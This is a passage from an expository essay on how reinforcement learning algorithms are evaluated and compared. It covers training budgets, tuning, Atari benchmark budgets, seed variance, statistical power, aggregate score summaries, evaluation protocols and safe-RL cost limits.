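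A single sensitivity score doesn't show how many hyperparameters need tuning, so Adkins and colleagues also count the fewest that must be tuned separately for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. A needs none, but B needs one because its best single setting reaches only 77.5 / 90, or 86%, of that score. Some versions of PPO stopped improving after three of the four hyperparameters were tuned, while others improved with each one.

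The hyperparameters that need tuning can also change with the task. Eimer and colleagues found that one or two hyperparameters usually accounted for most of the effect in each environment, but which ones mattered differed between environments. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot, the clip range on Pendulum and λ on the small grid worlds of MiniGrid. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* likewise reports that the importance of the learning rate varies substantially between datasets. A study that tunes only the learning rate, even with equal care for every algorithm, may therefore tune PPO well on Acrobot but poorly on Pendulum.

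## What an equal training budget makes equal

After choosing the settings, researchers must decide how long each algorithm may train. BenchMARL gives every algorithm in a benchmark the same limit on frames of experience, and many published comparisons do something similar. But algorithms differ greatly in how much computation they do per frame, and one that leads after a short run may fall behind in a long one.

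### Steps, updates, computation and time

A harness can equalise at least four kinds of budget:

- **Environment steps** count the agent's experience. They are the natural limit when experience is expensive, as on a real robot.
- **Gradient updates** count how often the algorithm adjusts its network's weights.
- **Computation** counts arithmetic operations, so it also depends on the size of the network and of each batch.
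- **Wall-clock time** runs from start to finish. It includes the simulator's share and depends on the hardware.

Suppose a harness gives two algorithms a million steps each. The on-policy algorithm collects 10,000 steps at a time, divides them into 20 batches of 500, and goes through the batches ten times. It makes one update per batch, so it makes 200 updates per cycle and 20,000 in total. The off-policy algorithm makes one update after every step, using 256 stored steps. Each update takes 5 milliseconds. A step takes 0.1 milliseconds in a fast simulator and 50 milliseconds on a robot.

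| | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Gradient updates | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Training examples processed | 10 million | 256 million |
| Time with the fast simulator | 200 seconds | 5,100 seconds |
| Time with the robot | 50,100 seconds | 55,000 seconds |

With equal steps, the off-policy algorithm makes 50 times as many updates as the on-policy one and takes about 25 times as long in the simulator. If the harness stopped both at 20,000 updates, the off-policy algorithm would get only 20,000 steps of experience. If it gave both 5,100 seconds in the simulator, the on-policy algorithm would get 25.5 million steps. On the robot, the two algorithms take nearly the same time because most of that time is spent collecting experience.

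BenchMARL lets the user set this balance and limit a run by cycles instead of frames. Under the same cycle limit, two algorithms that collect different amounts of experience per cycle will train on different totals.

*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) calls the number of updates per unit of data the updates-to-data ratio. It is 0.02 for the on-policy algorithm above and 1 for the off-policy one. Giving every algorithm the same ratio would not be neutral either, because extra updates help some algorithms and harm others. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus tested this with DrQ, which shifts each stored image by a few random pixels each time it is reused. They replaced one update on 512 stored steps with four updates on 128 steps each, keeping the number of examples processed the same. DrQ learned more from its limited experience,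 but without the shifts, the same algorithm got worse on some tasks.

### What counts as a step

In Atari, each action normally lasts four frames. Researchers give the budget of the field's large benchmark in frames and that of its small one, Atari 100k, in actions. The large benchmark's 200 million frames are 50 million actions, as *Counteractive RL* (2026) notes, so its budget is 500 times that of Atari 100k, not 2,000 times, as dividing 200 million by 100,000 would imply. The two budgets are about 39 days and just under two hours of playing time. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the confusing units in a footnote, but the same footnote wrongly converts 200 million frames to 500,000 actions instead of 50 million.

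Robot benchmarks have the same problem. In one that Kostrikov and colleagues used, each action lasts two, four or eight steps, depending on the task. Their algorithm, DrQ, makes one update per action, so a budget of 100,000 steps allows about 50,000 updates on Finger Spin but only 12,500 on Cartpole Swingup.

Researchers may also leave some experience out of the step count. On Cheetah Run, SLAC scored 391 to DrQ's 344 at 100,000 steps. But SLAC's count omitted another 100,000 steps of initial exploration, while DrQ's included its 1,000 exploration steps.

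### Atari algorithms at two budgets

Researchers who designed algorithms for Atari 100k often compared them with versions of Rainbow, which combines DQN with six improvements and had performed very well at 200 million frames. Korkmaz (2026) argues in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* that this choice rests on an unstated assumption that the best algorithm with a lot of experience is also the best with little.

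Korkmaz trained algorithms on Atari games at both budgets. The table gives human-normalised scores for DQN and six variants at 100,000 actions. The 20th percentile describes performance on the games where an algorithm scores lower.

| Algorithm | Change to DQN | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |
| Double DQN | Corrects overestimated returns | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
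| Dueling | Estimates the value of a situation and of each action in it separately | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| Prioritized replay | Reuses some experiences more often | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| C51 | Learns the probabilities of a fixed list of returns | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| QR-DQN | Learns a distribution of returns without a fixed list | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | Learns a more flexible distribution | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |

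With 200 million frames of training, the algorithms that do well are those that learn a distribution of returns. But with 100,000 actions, the 2016 dueling network has the highest median score, 2.4 times that of C51, which comes second. It also does best on the weaker games, though it ranks third by mean score, behind Double DQN and C51.

Dueling also compares well with some methods designed for the small budget. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) lists scores for six of them. Dueling's median of 0.230 is above those of SimPLe (0.144), DER (0.161), CURL (0.175) and OTRainbow (0.204), but below those of DrQ (0.268) and SPR (0.415). By mean score, it beats only DER and OTRainbow. The scores come from different programs, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

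The hyperparameters may explain part of dueling's lead. Korkmaz gave all the small-budget baselines the hyperparameters that DrQ's developers had chosen for an agent with a dueling network. C51 and IQN might have done better with hyperparameters chosen for them.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues recount that SimPLe's developers introduced Atari 100k and showed that SimPLe beat Rainbow on it. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for the small budget and called the result Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER). Although DER was essentially the same algorithm as Rainbow, it beat SimPLe by median score (0.161 to 0.144), but lost by mean score (0.285 to 0.443). Someone who moves an algorithm to a new budget without retuning it is testing the old settings as well as the algorithm.

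### How much DrQ improved on its baseline

On Atari, DrQ adds random image shifts to an agent with a dueling network. Korkmaz reports that a plain dueling network scores 11% below the original DrQ results and 15% above a later reimplementation of DrQ, and contrasts this with the "82% gain reported in the original paper". The 82% is DrQ's gain over DER, a different baseline, so the dueling result doesn't contradict it. Korkmaz's complaint is that DrQ's developers made the improvement look larger than it was by choosing a weak baseline.

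Korkmaz's percentages refer to the 2021 conference version of the DrQ paper. The medians in the 2020 version put DrQ 66% above DER, 31% above OTRainbow and 16% above Korkmaz's dueling agent.

Korkmaz also says that DrQ's developers never compared it with the algorithm they built it on, but the 2020 version of the DrQ paper includes that comparison. Kostrikov and colleagues tested their base agent, which combines DQN with a dueling network, double Q-learning and ten-step returns, without the image shifts that DrQ adds. Its median score was 0.058, compared with 0.268 for DrQ.

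The disagreement is therefore about how good the baseline is. The image shifts multiplied the score by more than four if 0.058 is right, but added about 16% if Korkmaz's 0.230 is right. The two agents may not be identical and ran in different software, and differences between implementations can be large, so we can't tell from the published numbers which baseline is right. A controlled test in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* provides separate evidence that image augmentation helps. Adding it to Rainbow raised the median from 0.204 to 0.346 and doubled the mean. I trust the claim that augmentation works on Atari 100k more than any particular estimate of DrQ's gain.

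### A theorem about small and large models

Korkmaz also gives a mathematical reason why rankings can reverse. The theorem concerns regret, which is the total reward an agent loses over all its training episodes compared with the best possible policy. It covers agents that estimate returns as a weighted sum of d features. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the length of an episode, the best regret that an algorithm can guarantee after K episodes is:

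regret ≈ d√K + √d × I × K

The number of features, d, is the model's capacity. The inherent Bellman error, I, measures how badly the model fits the problem even with unlimited data. The first term is the performance lost while learning the weights, and the second is the performance lost because the model is imperfect. The second grows faster, so it eventually becomes the larger of the two.

Suppose a small model has 25 features and an error of 0.01, and a large model has 100 features and an error of 0.001. After 10,000 episodes, the formula gives the small model a regret of 3,000 and the large one 10,100. After 100 million episodes, the small model has a regret of 5.25 million and the large one 2 million. The large model has the lower regret after about 3.5 million episodes.

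Korkmaz proves that such reversals can happen. A lower-capacity model can have lower regret with little data, even though a larger and more accurate model has lower regret with abundant data. This refutes the assumption that rankings always carry over. But Korkmaz also claims that performance with abundant data carries no relevant information about performance with little data. That doesn't follow from the theorem, and the Atari results count against it. Researchers developed all six variants of DQN at the large budget, and all six also scored higher than DQN at the small one, although IQN's lead in the median is within the margin of error.

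The theorem is also only loosely connected to Atari. It compares worst cases in two classes of problems, which share the same transitions but can have different rewards. Its features are fixed, whereas Atari networks learn their own. Regret counts every training episode, while Atari 100k normally scores the agent after training. The theorem doesn't show that 100,000 actions and 200 million frames fall on opposite sides of a crossing.

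Capacity explains only some of the results in the table. C51, QR-DQN and IQN learn increasingly flexible distributions, and their scores fall in that order, as one would expect if flexibility requires more data. But DQN is simpler than all three and does worst. Double DQN changes how DQN calculates its targets without needing a larger network, and its mean score is twice DQN's.

Korkmaz argues that if two actions differ in average return by ε, an error of size ε in one action's return distribution can be enough to reverse their order. Learning the probabilities of k possible returns that accurately takes roughly k/ε² samples, or about 5,100 for C51's 51 returns and an ε of 0.1. However, C51 chooses actions by their average return, and errors in a distribution can cancel out in the average, so it may choose correctly with far fewer samples.

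A large network can also do well with little experience if the training method suits it. Kostrikov and colleagues trained SAC with image networks of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters, and the larger ones did worse. With random image shifts, they all performed about equally well. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) presents BBF, an agent that beats human performance on Atari 100k with a larger network than usual, but reports that a larger network isn't sufficient on its own.

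### Curves, several budgets and target scores

Researchers can avoid choosing a single budget by publishing whole learning curves. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, plot the scores of several Atari algorithms up to 200 million frames, with uncertainty bands. Readers can see whether two curves cross and compare the algorithms at the budget they care about. If the researchers also recorded elapsed time, they can plot the same runs against hours.

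However, an early point on a long training curve isn't always the same as the end of a short run. Some algorithms take many random actions at first and gradually take fewer. By default, BenchMARL spreads this decrease over a third of the total budget, so it ends at 1 million frames in a run of 3 million and at 10 million in a run of 30 million. After 3 million frames, the agent in the longer run is still exploring heavily, so it may do worse than one trained for only 3 million.

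The ranking of two algorithms can change with the training budget, so it is safer to do separate runs at several budgets and retune for each. In results that Kostrikov and colleagues collected for Cheetah Run, CURL led PlaNet by 307 to 165 at 100,000 steps, but PlaNet led by 568 to 500 at 500,000.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues propose a score that helps identify which hyperparameters need retuning when the budget changes. They rank the values of a hyperparameter at each budget and measure how far each value moves in the ranking. If three learning rates rank first, second and third at one budget and in the opposite order at another, they move by 2, 0 and 2 places. Dividing each move by 2, the largest possible, and averaging the results gives a score of (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. A hyperparameter with a score near 0 can probably keep its value.

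Adding a small budget to a large-budget study takes fairly little extra compute. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a run on Atari 100k took three to five hours on one graphics card, while five runs on each of more than 50 games at the large budget take over 1,000 days of GPU time. A large-budget run therefore takes roughly four days, and a small-budget run adds about 3–5% to that time before any retuning. Adding a large budget to a small-budget study is much harder.

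A third option is to fix a target score and measure the budget each algorithm needs to reach it. Korkmaz finds that the algorithms that learn distributions need orders of magnitude more experience to match the score that dueling reaches on a small budget. A difference in budget is easier to interpret than a difference in normalised scores, but it depends on the target. A low target favours algorithms that improve quickly at first, and an algorithm that never reaches a high target has no result, so it makes sense to report results for several targets.

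A target also lets researchers put a price on experience. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) combines computation C and data D into one budget:

F = C + δD

Here δ is the weight given to a unit of data relative to computation. The paper finds that an algorithm can often reach the same score with less data and more computation, so its position depends on how often it updates. A comparison that tests only one updates-to-data ratio may miss the most efficient way to use an algorithm.

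Suppose the off-policy algorithm in the earlier example reaches the target after 1 million steps and 5,000 seconds of updates, while the on-policy one needs 10 million steps and 1,000 seconds of updates. In the fast simulator, where a step takes 0.1 milliseconds, the off-policy algorithm needs 5,100 seconds in total and the on-policy one 2,000. On the robot, the off-policy algorithm needs about 15 hours and the on-policy one almost six days. Their total times are equal when a step takes about 0.44 milliseconds.

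## Random seeds, summary scores and statistical error

Even with correct code, fair settings and equal budgets, one algorithm can score higher than another by luck, because every run depends on its random seed. Henderson and colleagues showed this by running TRPO, PPO's predecessor, ten times on HalfCheetah and changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, and the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test comparing the groups, averaged over the whole of training, gave a p-value of 0.0016.

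A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there is no real difference. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Both groups used the same algorithm, so the significant result was a false positive.

One split can't show how often this happens. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and if all ten scores differ, one of those splits puts the five best runs together. False alarms can also occur without an unlucky split. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) ran two algorithms five times each on HalfCheetah and got a p-value of 0.031, with a 95% interval for the difference of 259 to 1,564 points. The two algorithms actually performed equally well, though many readers would accept this result as evidence that one was better.

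### What a few runs can detect

A test can also miss a real difference. Statistical power is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and aim for 80% power.

Power depends on how large the difference is compared with the spread between runs. Let Δ be the true difference between two algorithms' mean scores, and σ the standard deviation between runs of the same algorithm. Each algorithm then needs roughly this many runs:

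n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

In the formula for the number of runs, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive and 0.84 to 80% power. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models, calculates the number of runs for a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99.

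In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) measured statistical power by simulation. They repeatedly drew scores from two normal distributions and applied Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming that both algorithms' scores have the same spread. The table shows how often the test found the difference.

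| Runs per algorithm | Difference of 0.5 standard deviations | Difference of 1 | Difference of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | about 100% |

With five runs per algorithm, the test misses a difference of one standard deviation almost three-quarters of the time. Even with 50 runs per algorithm, it has only 69% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation.

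Colas and colleagues also ran SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah, 192 times each. SAC's mean was higher by 0.93 standard deviations, which they call a relatively strong effect. They estimate that detecting it takes 10 to 15 runs per algorithm, while the formula above gives about 18. By either estimate, a study with three or five runs would probably have missed it.

Small studies that find a significant difference tend to exaggerate its size. With five runs per algorithm, the observed gap must be at least about 1.46 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level in a t-test. If the true gap is only half a standard deviation, studies that report a significant win will usually overstate it greatly.

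Welch's test assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed. A rank test avoids this assumption by using only the order of the scores, but it can't give a low p-value when there are very few runs. Three runs of A and three of B can finish in 20 different orders, if we treat runs of the same algorithm as interchangeable. The two most extreme are AAABBB and BBBAAA, so the lowest p-value an exact two-sided test can give is 2/20, or 0.1. This isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level, even though every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other. With five runs each, there are 252 orders, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

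Resampling can't make up for having too few runs. The bootstrap estimates how much an average might vary by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the observed scores. In simulations by Colas and colleagues where the true difference was half a standard deviation, the bootstrap test reported a difference 30% of the time with two runs per algorithm and 21% with five. A sound test shouldn't detect a real difference more often with less data, so the higher figure for two runs is a sign that the test finds differences too readily. Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 50 runs. They recommend Welch's test, with a stricter significance level such as 0.01 if the scores may not be normally distributed.

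### Thirty-six comparisons at once

Each comparison carries a 5% risk of a false positive, so the expected number of false positives grows with the number of comparisons, as it did when Hundal and colleagues tested 56 games. BenchMARL's nine algorithms form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good, tests at the 5% level would find 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 false differences on average. Testing each pair separately on BenchMARL's three tasks would raise this to 5.4.

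The Bonferroni correction for those games lowers the threshold to 0.05 / 36, or about 0.0014. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it makes real differences harder to find. An exact rank test can't reach 0.0014 with fewer than seven runs per algorithm.

Researchers can keep more statistical power by choosing a few comparisons before they see the results. BenchMARL's most informative comparisons were the three between closely related algorithms, such as MAPPO and IPPO. For three comparisons, the corrected significance level is 0.017. A rank test with five runs per algorithm can reach that level, but only if nearly every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other.

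Agarwal and colleagues prefer to avoid significance tests because people misread their yes-or-no answers. A non-significant result may only mean there were too few runs, and a trivial difference becomes significant with enough runs. They recommend reporting an interval for the size of the difference instead. For example, with five runs per game on Atari 100k, they estimate SPR's gain in median score over DrQ at between −0.09 and 0.18, so the data are compatible with a substantial gain, no gain or a small loss.

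The disagreement with Colas and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because a confidence interval gives the result of a significance test and also estimates the size of the difference. If a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, the matching test is significant at the 5% level. Intervals don't solve the problem of multiple comparisons, though. Out of 36 intervals at the 95% level, an average of 1.8 will miss the true difference.

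### Seeds, episodes and failed runs

Testing each agent for longer takes much less computation than training more agents, but it reduces a different source of noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which examines a comparison of agents with and without memory, separates the effects of the training seed, the maps used for testing and chance within the test episodes. Using more seeds reduces the first source of noise, using more maps reduces the second, and running more evaluations reduces the third.

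Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between training runs and 20 between test episodes of the same agent. With five runs and ten test episodes per run, the standard error of the mean is √(100/5 + 400/50), or about 5.3 points. Testing each agent for 1,000 episodes lowers it only to 4.5. Training 20 agents and testing each for ten episodes lowers it to 2.6.

Giving every algorithm the same seeds doesn't remove the noise. BenchMARL may run both MAPPO and QMIX with seed 0, but the algorithms use the random numbers differently, so the two runs aren't a matched pair. Even the same algorithm may give a different result when rerun with the same seed. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER, the version of Rainbow for limited training data, 100 times per game and then repeated the runs with the same seeds. The correlation between the two sets of scores was small, because graphics cards don't always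 do calculations in the same order.

An average can also describe a level of performance that no agent reached, as it did for DQN on Mountain Car. Imagine that 70 out of 100 runs score 800 and the other 30 score 0. The mean is 560, with a 95% interval from about 488 to 632, but no run scored near that range. The standard deviation is 367, so even the range within one standard deviation of the mean, from 193 to 927, leaves out the runs that scored 0. More runs would narrow the interval for the mean without making the agents more reliable.

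Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern on a pendulum swing-up task, where 30% of PPO runs failed and their scores fell outside one standard deviation of the mean. They trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, and only about 32% of the resulting score distributions passed a test for normality.

They recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, as a share of the range of possible scores. This share would be 80% in the invented example, where scores can range from 0 to 1,000. It never exceeded 5% in the supervised learning experiments that Tanaka and Mahmood ran for comparison.

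Someone who can train several agents and keep the best may not mind a 30% failure rate. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that "run A five times and keep the best" is a different algorithm from A. To evaluate it, researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure several times, and a fair comparison would also give its rivals five times the usual training budget.

### Twelve scores and several summaries

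Researchers usually combine the runs from all tasks into one number. Suppose an algorithm has three runs on each of four tasks, with these normalised scores:

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.0 |

If 1 is human level, the algorithm fell short of it in 11 of the 12 runs. Four common summaries give a mixed picture:

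| Summary | Calculation | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum of the scores divided by 12 | 1.05 | One run supplies more than half the total |
| Median | Midpoint of the two middle scores | 0.55 | How good or bad the other scores are |
| Interquartile mean | Mean after dropping the lowest and highest quarter of the runs | 0.55 | Everything in tasks 1 and 4 |
| Optimality gap | Average shortfall from 1, counting higher scores as 1 | 0.45 | All progress beyond human level |

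Judged by the mean, the algorithm appears slightly better than a human, but the mean would be 0.51 without the score of 7.0. The optimality gap, for which lower values are better, ignores the amount by which that score exceeds 1. If the algorithm scored 0 in all three runs of task 1, the gap would grow to 0.50 and the mean would fall to 1.00, but the median and interquartile mean would both still be 0.55.

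A performance profile keeps more of the information. For each possible score τ, it plots the share of runs that scored above τ:

F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (total number of runs)

In the example, F is 83% at 0.25, 50% at 0.5 and 8% at 1. If one algorithm's curve is above another's everywhere, it had the larger share of good runs, whatever score counts as good. On large suites the curves often cross, so researchers still want a single number. A profile also doesn't show which tasks produced the low scores.

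Researchers can compare two algorithms, A and B, by calculating the probability of improvement. They pair every run of A with every run of B on the same task, calculate the share of pairs that A wins, counting a tie as half a win, and average this share over the tasks. An algorithm that always wins by 0.01 on three tasks and always loses by 5 on the fourth gets 0.75, because the size of the wins and losses doesn't matter. Agarwal and colleagues applied this to Procgen, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Several algorithms that their developers had presented as improvements on an earlier one had only a 50–70% chance of beating it.

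#### An interval for the summary

All these numbers should be reported with a confidence interval, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing it with the stratified bootstrap. For each task, a program draws three runs with replacement from the original three, then calculates the summary from all the drawn runs. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. "Stratified" means that the program resamples each task separately, so the number of runs per task stays the same.

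For the twelve scores, the interval for the mean is about 0.5 to 2.1. It is wide because a sample may include the score of 7.0 up to three times or not at all. The interval for the interquartile mean is only about 0.52 to 0.58. The three scores from task 1 are always the lowest and the three from task 4 are always the highest, so the interquartile mean never uses them, and its narrow interval reflects the uncertainty in tasks 2 and 3 only.

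The interquartile mean became popular because it needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. Agarwal and colleagues trained several algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k, then drew smaller sets of runs from the results. In one test, they compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs per game with the median, and a 10% improvement took 100. The interquartile mean needed far fewer. The median was also biased. With five runs, SPR's median was on average 0.03 higher than with 100, a difference of more than a third of SPR's lead over DrQ.

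The intervals become unreliable with few runs. On Atari 100k, Agarwal and colleagues found that stratified intervals were about right with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, recommends at least 100 runs per algorithm and task. The two studies checked intervals for different summaries, so they don't directly contradict each other. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores, so ten may be enough for an overall score even though intervals for a single game often need more than 30 runs.

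Agarwal and colleagues also computed their intervals for results at 200 million frames. The intervals for C51 and for DQN with a newer optimizer overlapped considerably, although C51 has a reputation as a substantial improvement on DQN. With five runs per game, the size of C51's advantage is therefore uncertain.

#### The score of a single run

Researchers have to decide what counts as the score of one run before they average across runs. The standard choice on Atari is the agent's performance at the end of training. CURL's published results instead used the best of ten evaluations made during training, which rewards lucky evaluations. CURL's published median on Atari 100k was slightly higher than DER's. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's method, it came out far above CURL's published result, so the published medians had ranked the two algorithms in the wrong order.

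### When trimming removes the hard tasks

The interquartile mean is meant to limit the influence of unusual runs, but in the example it removes two whole tasks. Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) object to it for this reason in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. If an algorithm fails on the same hard games in every run, those failures aren't due to chance, and a trimmed score may leave out what a researcher most needs to know.

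Their evidence comes from agents that learn a model of the game. They divided the 26 games of Atari 100k into 13 where four earlier agents had done well compared with humans and 13 where those agents had done badly. Of the agents compared, DIAMOND had the best overall mean, 1.46, but the lowest score on the harder half. Its average on the easier half was 21 times its average on the harder half. The usual summaries, including the interquartile mean, didn't show this gap.

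Some gap between the halves was inevitable because the researchers sorted the games by the results of four similar agents. But DIAMOND wasn't one of those four, so its last place on the harder half is evidence of a weakness.

Lim and colleagues propose combining the mean scores of the two halves, E for the easier and H for the harder, with a harmonic mean:

combined score = 2EH / (E + H)

An agent that averages 11 on the easier half and 0.1 on the harder half scores 0.20. An agent with 10 and 0.2 scores 0.39, although its ordinary mean is lower. The measure rewards progress on hard games, but it gives great weight to small differences near zero and doesn't work if either half has a negative mean. Lim and colleagues' own new agent, presented in the same paper, ranks first by this measure, so the measure needs support from other researchers' comparisons.

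Agarwal and colleagues suggest a simpler supplement, the mean of the lowest quarter of the runs. In the example, that mean is 0.2, and it would fall to 0 if the algorithm failed completely on task 1. Reporting it alongside the interquartile mean would answer much of the objection.

Trimming can also hide an algorithm's failures on a task it sometimes solves. *SUN* (2026), a paper on an exploration method, compares several algorithms on mazes and other tasks. One version of the method ranks second by interquartile mean but fifth by median, because some of its runs collapse on the two hardest mazes. The paper treats this as a reason to prefer the interquartile mean, which measures typical performance. That is reasonable if the collapses are just noise to be averaged out, but someone who has to rely on a single trained agent would probably trust the ranking by median more.

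Patterson and colleagues urge caution about dropping poor runs. Scientists who study rats in mazes sometimes exclude the worst animals because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no such explanation for a failed run, so they can't assume that the failure is unrelated to the algorithm.

### A standard protocol

Researchers who choose among these summaries after seeing the results may pick the one that favours their own algorithm. A protocol sets the choice in advance. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) proposes one for multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) in which the agents share a goal.

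"Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL" reviewed 75 papers from 2016 to 2022. A third of them gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and many left out how often the researchers tested the agents or for how many episodes. Published results for QMIX on the same StarCraft map differed even when the papers used the same version of the game and the same amount of training.

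The main defaults of the protocol are:

- Train each algorithm ten times on each task, for 2 million steps if it is off-policy and 20 million if it is on-policy.
- Test the agents for 32 episodes after every 10,000 steps of training.
- For the final score, take the best policy found during training and test it for another 320 episodes.
- Rescale the scores on each task so that the lowest result of any algorithm is 0 and the highest is 1.
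- Report the interquartile mean and optimality gap with stratified bootstrap intervals, along with performance profiles and the probability of improvement.
- Publish results for each task, the raw data, the code and all hyperparameters.

The protocol takes the best policy from each algorithm's training, as CURL's developers did, but then tests it again on new episodes, which removes most of the benefit of a lucky evaluation. A smaller imbalance remains, because an on-policy algorithm's best policy is chosen from 2,000 tests and an off-policy algorithm's from only 200. The extra choices may help an algorithm whose performance goes up and down during training. The larger step budget for on-policy algorithms is also a judgement about fairness. Gorsane and colleagues justify it on the grounds that these algorithms need more experience and that training times are similar in fast simulators, but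 it wouldn't suit a comparison on real robots.

The protocol also asks the developers of each suite to fix the list of tasks. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed results from 14 StarCraft maps on which QMIX had beaten VDN, a simpler method. When they used only six of the maps, QMIX's advantage disappeared.

BenchMARL's results files are detailed enough to compute most of these summaries, but its first published results used only three seeds per combination, short of ten.

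#### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The review by Gorsane and colleagues ends in 2022, and more recent evidence comes mainly from individual papers. The recommended tools have spread. According to Tanaka and Mahmood, the bootstrap interval for the interquartile mean is now one of the most popular measures of uncertainty. They criticize many papers for reporting it for all tasks together without showing how much the runs vary on any one task.

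*What Broke & Why* reports that almost nobody runs the hundred seeds needed to establish a 2-point gain, and Lu and colleagues' 2026 comparison of Atari agents used a single training seed per game. Fast simulators make larger studies practical in some areas. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how their intervals narrowed as they added seeds in *CRAX*, a suite of simulated robot tasks that runs on graphics cards. Most of the narrowing came by the fifth seed, and they chose ten.

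Simple theory predicts much the same pattern. For normally distributed scores, a 95% interval for the mean extends about 9.0 standard deviations in each direction with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. The interval narrows much more between two runs and five than between five and ten, and even with ten runs it is wide enough to hide a difference of half a standard deviation.

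### Ranking by return and safety cost

Some suites give each agent two scores that may conflict. In safe reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward for doing its task and a cost for doing something dangerous, such as hitting an obstacle or exceeding a speed limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used suite of this kind, and CRAX adapts some of its tasks. Both treat safety as a limit on the total cost of an episode. A robot that moves faster may earn more reward but also incur more cost, so which algorithm is better depends on how we weigh reward against cost.

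Suppose three algorithms have these average results:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 24 |
| C | 78 | 10 |

Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its cost per episode is below 25, and award a win to the safe algorithm with the highest return. B wins under this rule, but C would win if the limit were 20.

Another rule subtracts a fixed penalty from the return for each unit of cost. At a penalty of 0.1, A wins with a score of 94. At 0.5, C wins with 73, ahead of A with 70 and B with 68. B never wins, because it beats C only when the penalty is below about 0.14 and A only when it is above about 0.56. A limit gives no credit for being safer than required, so it suits a legal standard or a physical tolerance. When someone has to pay for the damage, a penalty is more suitable because each further accident matters.

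Researchers can avoid the choice by plotting both scores. None of these three algorithms is better than another on both return and cost, so the plot would be accurate but would not rank them. Repeating the comparison at several limits would show which algorithm suits which requirement, and Tomilin and colleagues include such a study.

Chance matters more when an average cost is close to the limit. If B's average cost of 24 has a standard error of 3, its 95% interval is about 18 to 30, so a repeat of the study could easily put B over the limit and make C the winner. An average within the limit may also hide a dangerous agent. For example, nine runs with a cost of 16 and one with a cost of 96 average 24. The interquartile mean would make B look even safer, at 16, because it would discard the dangerous run. Reporting the worst runs and the share of runs that exceed the limit makes more sense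 for safety costs.

Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe algorithms and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, training each for 500 million steps. No safe algorithm was best on all the tasks. The scoring rule probably suits some of the algorithms better than others. One version of PPO subtracts a penalty for unsafe behavior from the reward using a fixed weight, while another keeps adjusting the weight to meet the safety limit. The second version trains for the scoring rule used in the comparison, but the first might do better if the scores used its fixed weight. The main scores also measure only the final policy. Accidents during training matter too for a robot that learns in the real world, and Tomilin and colleagues report those separately.

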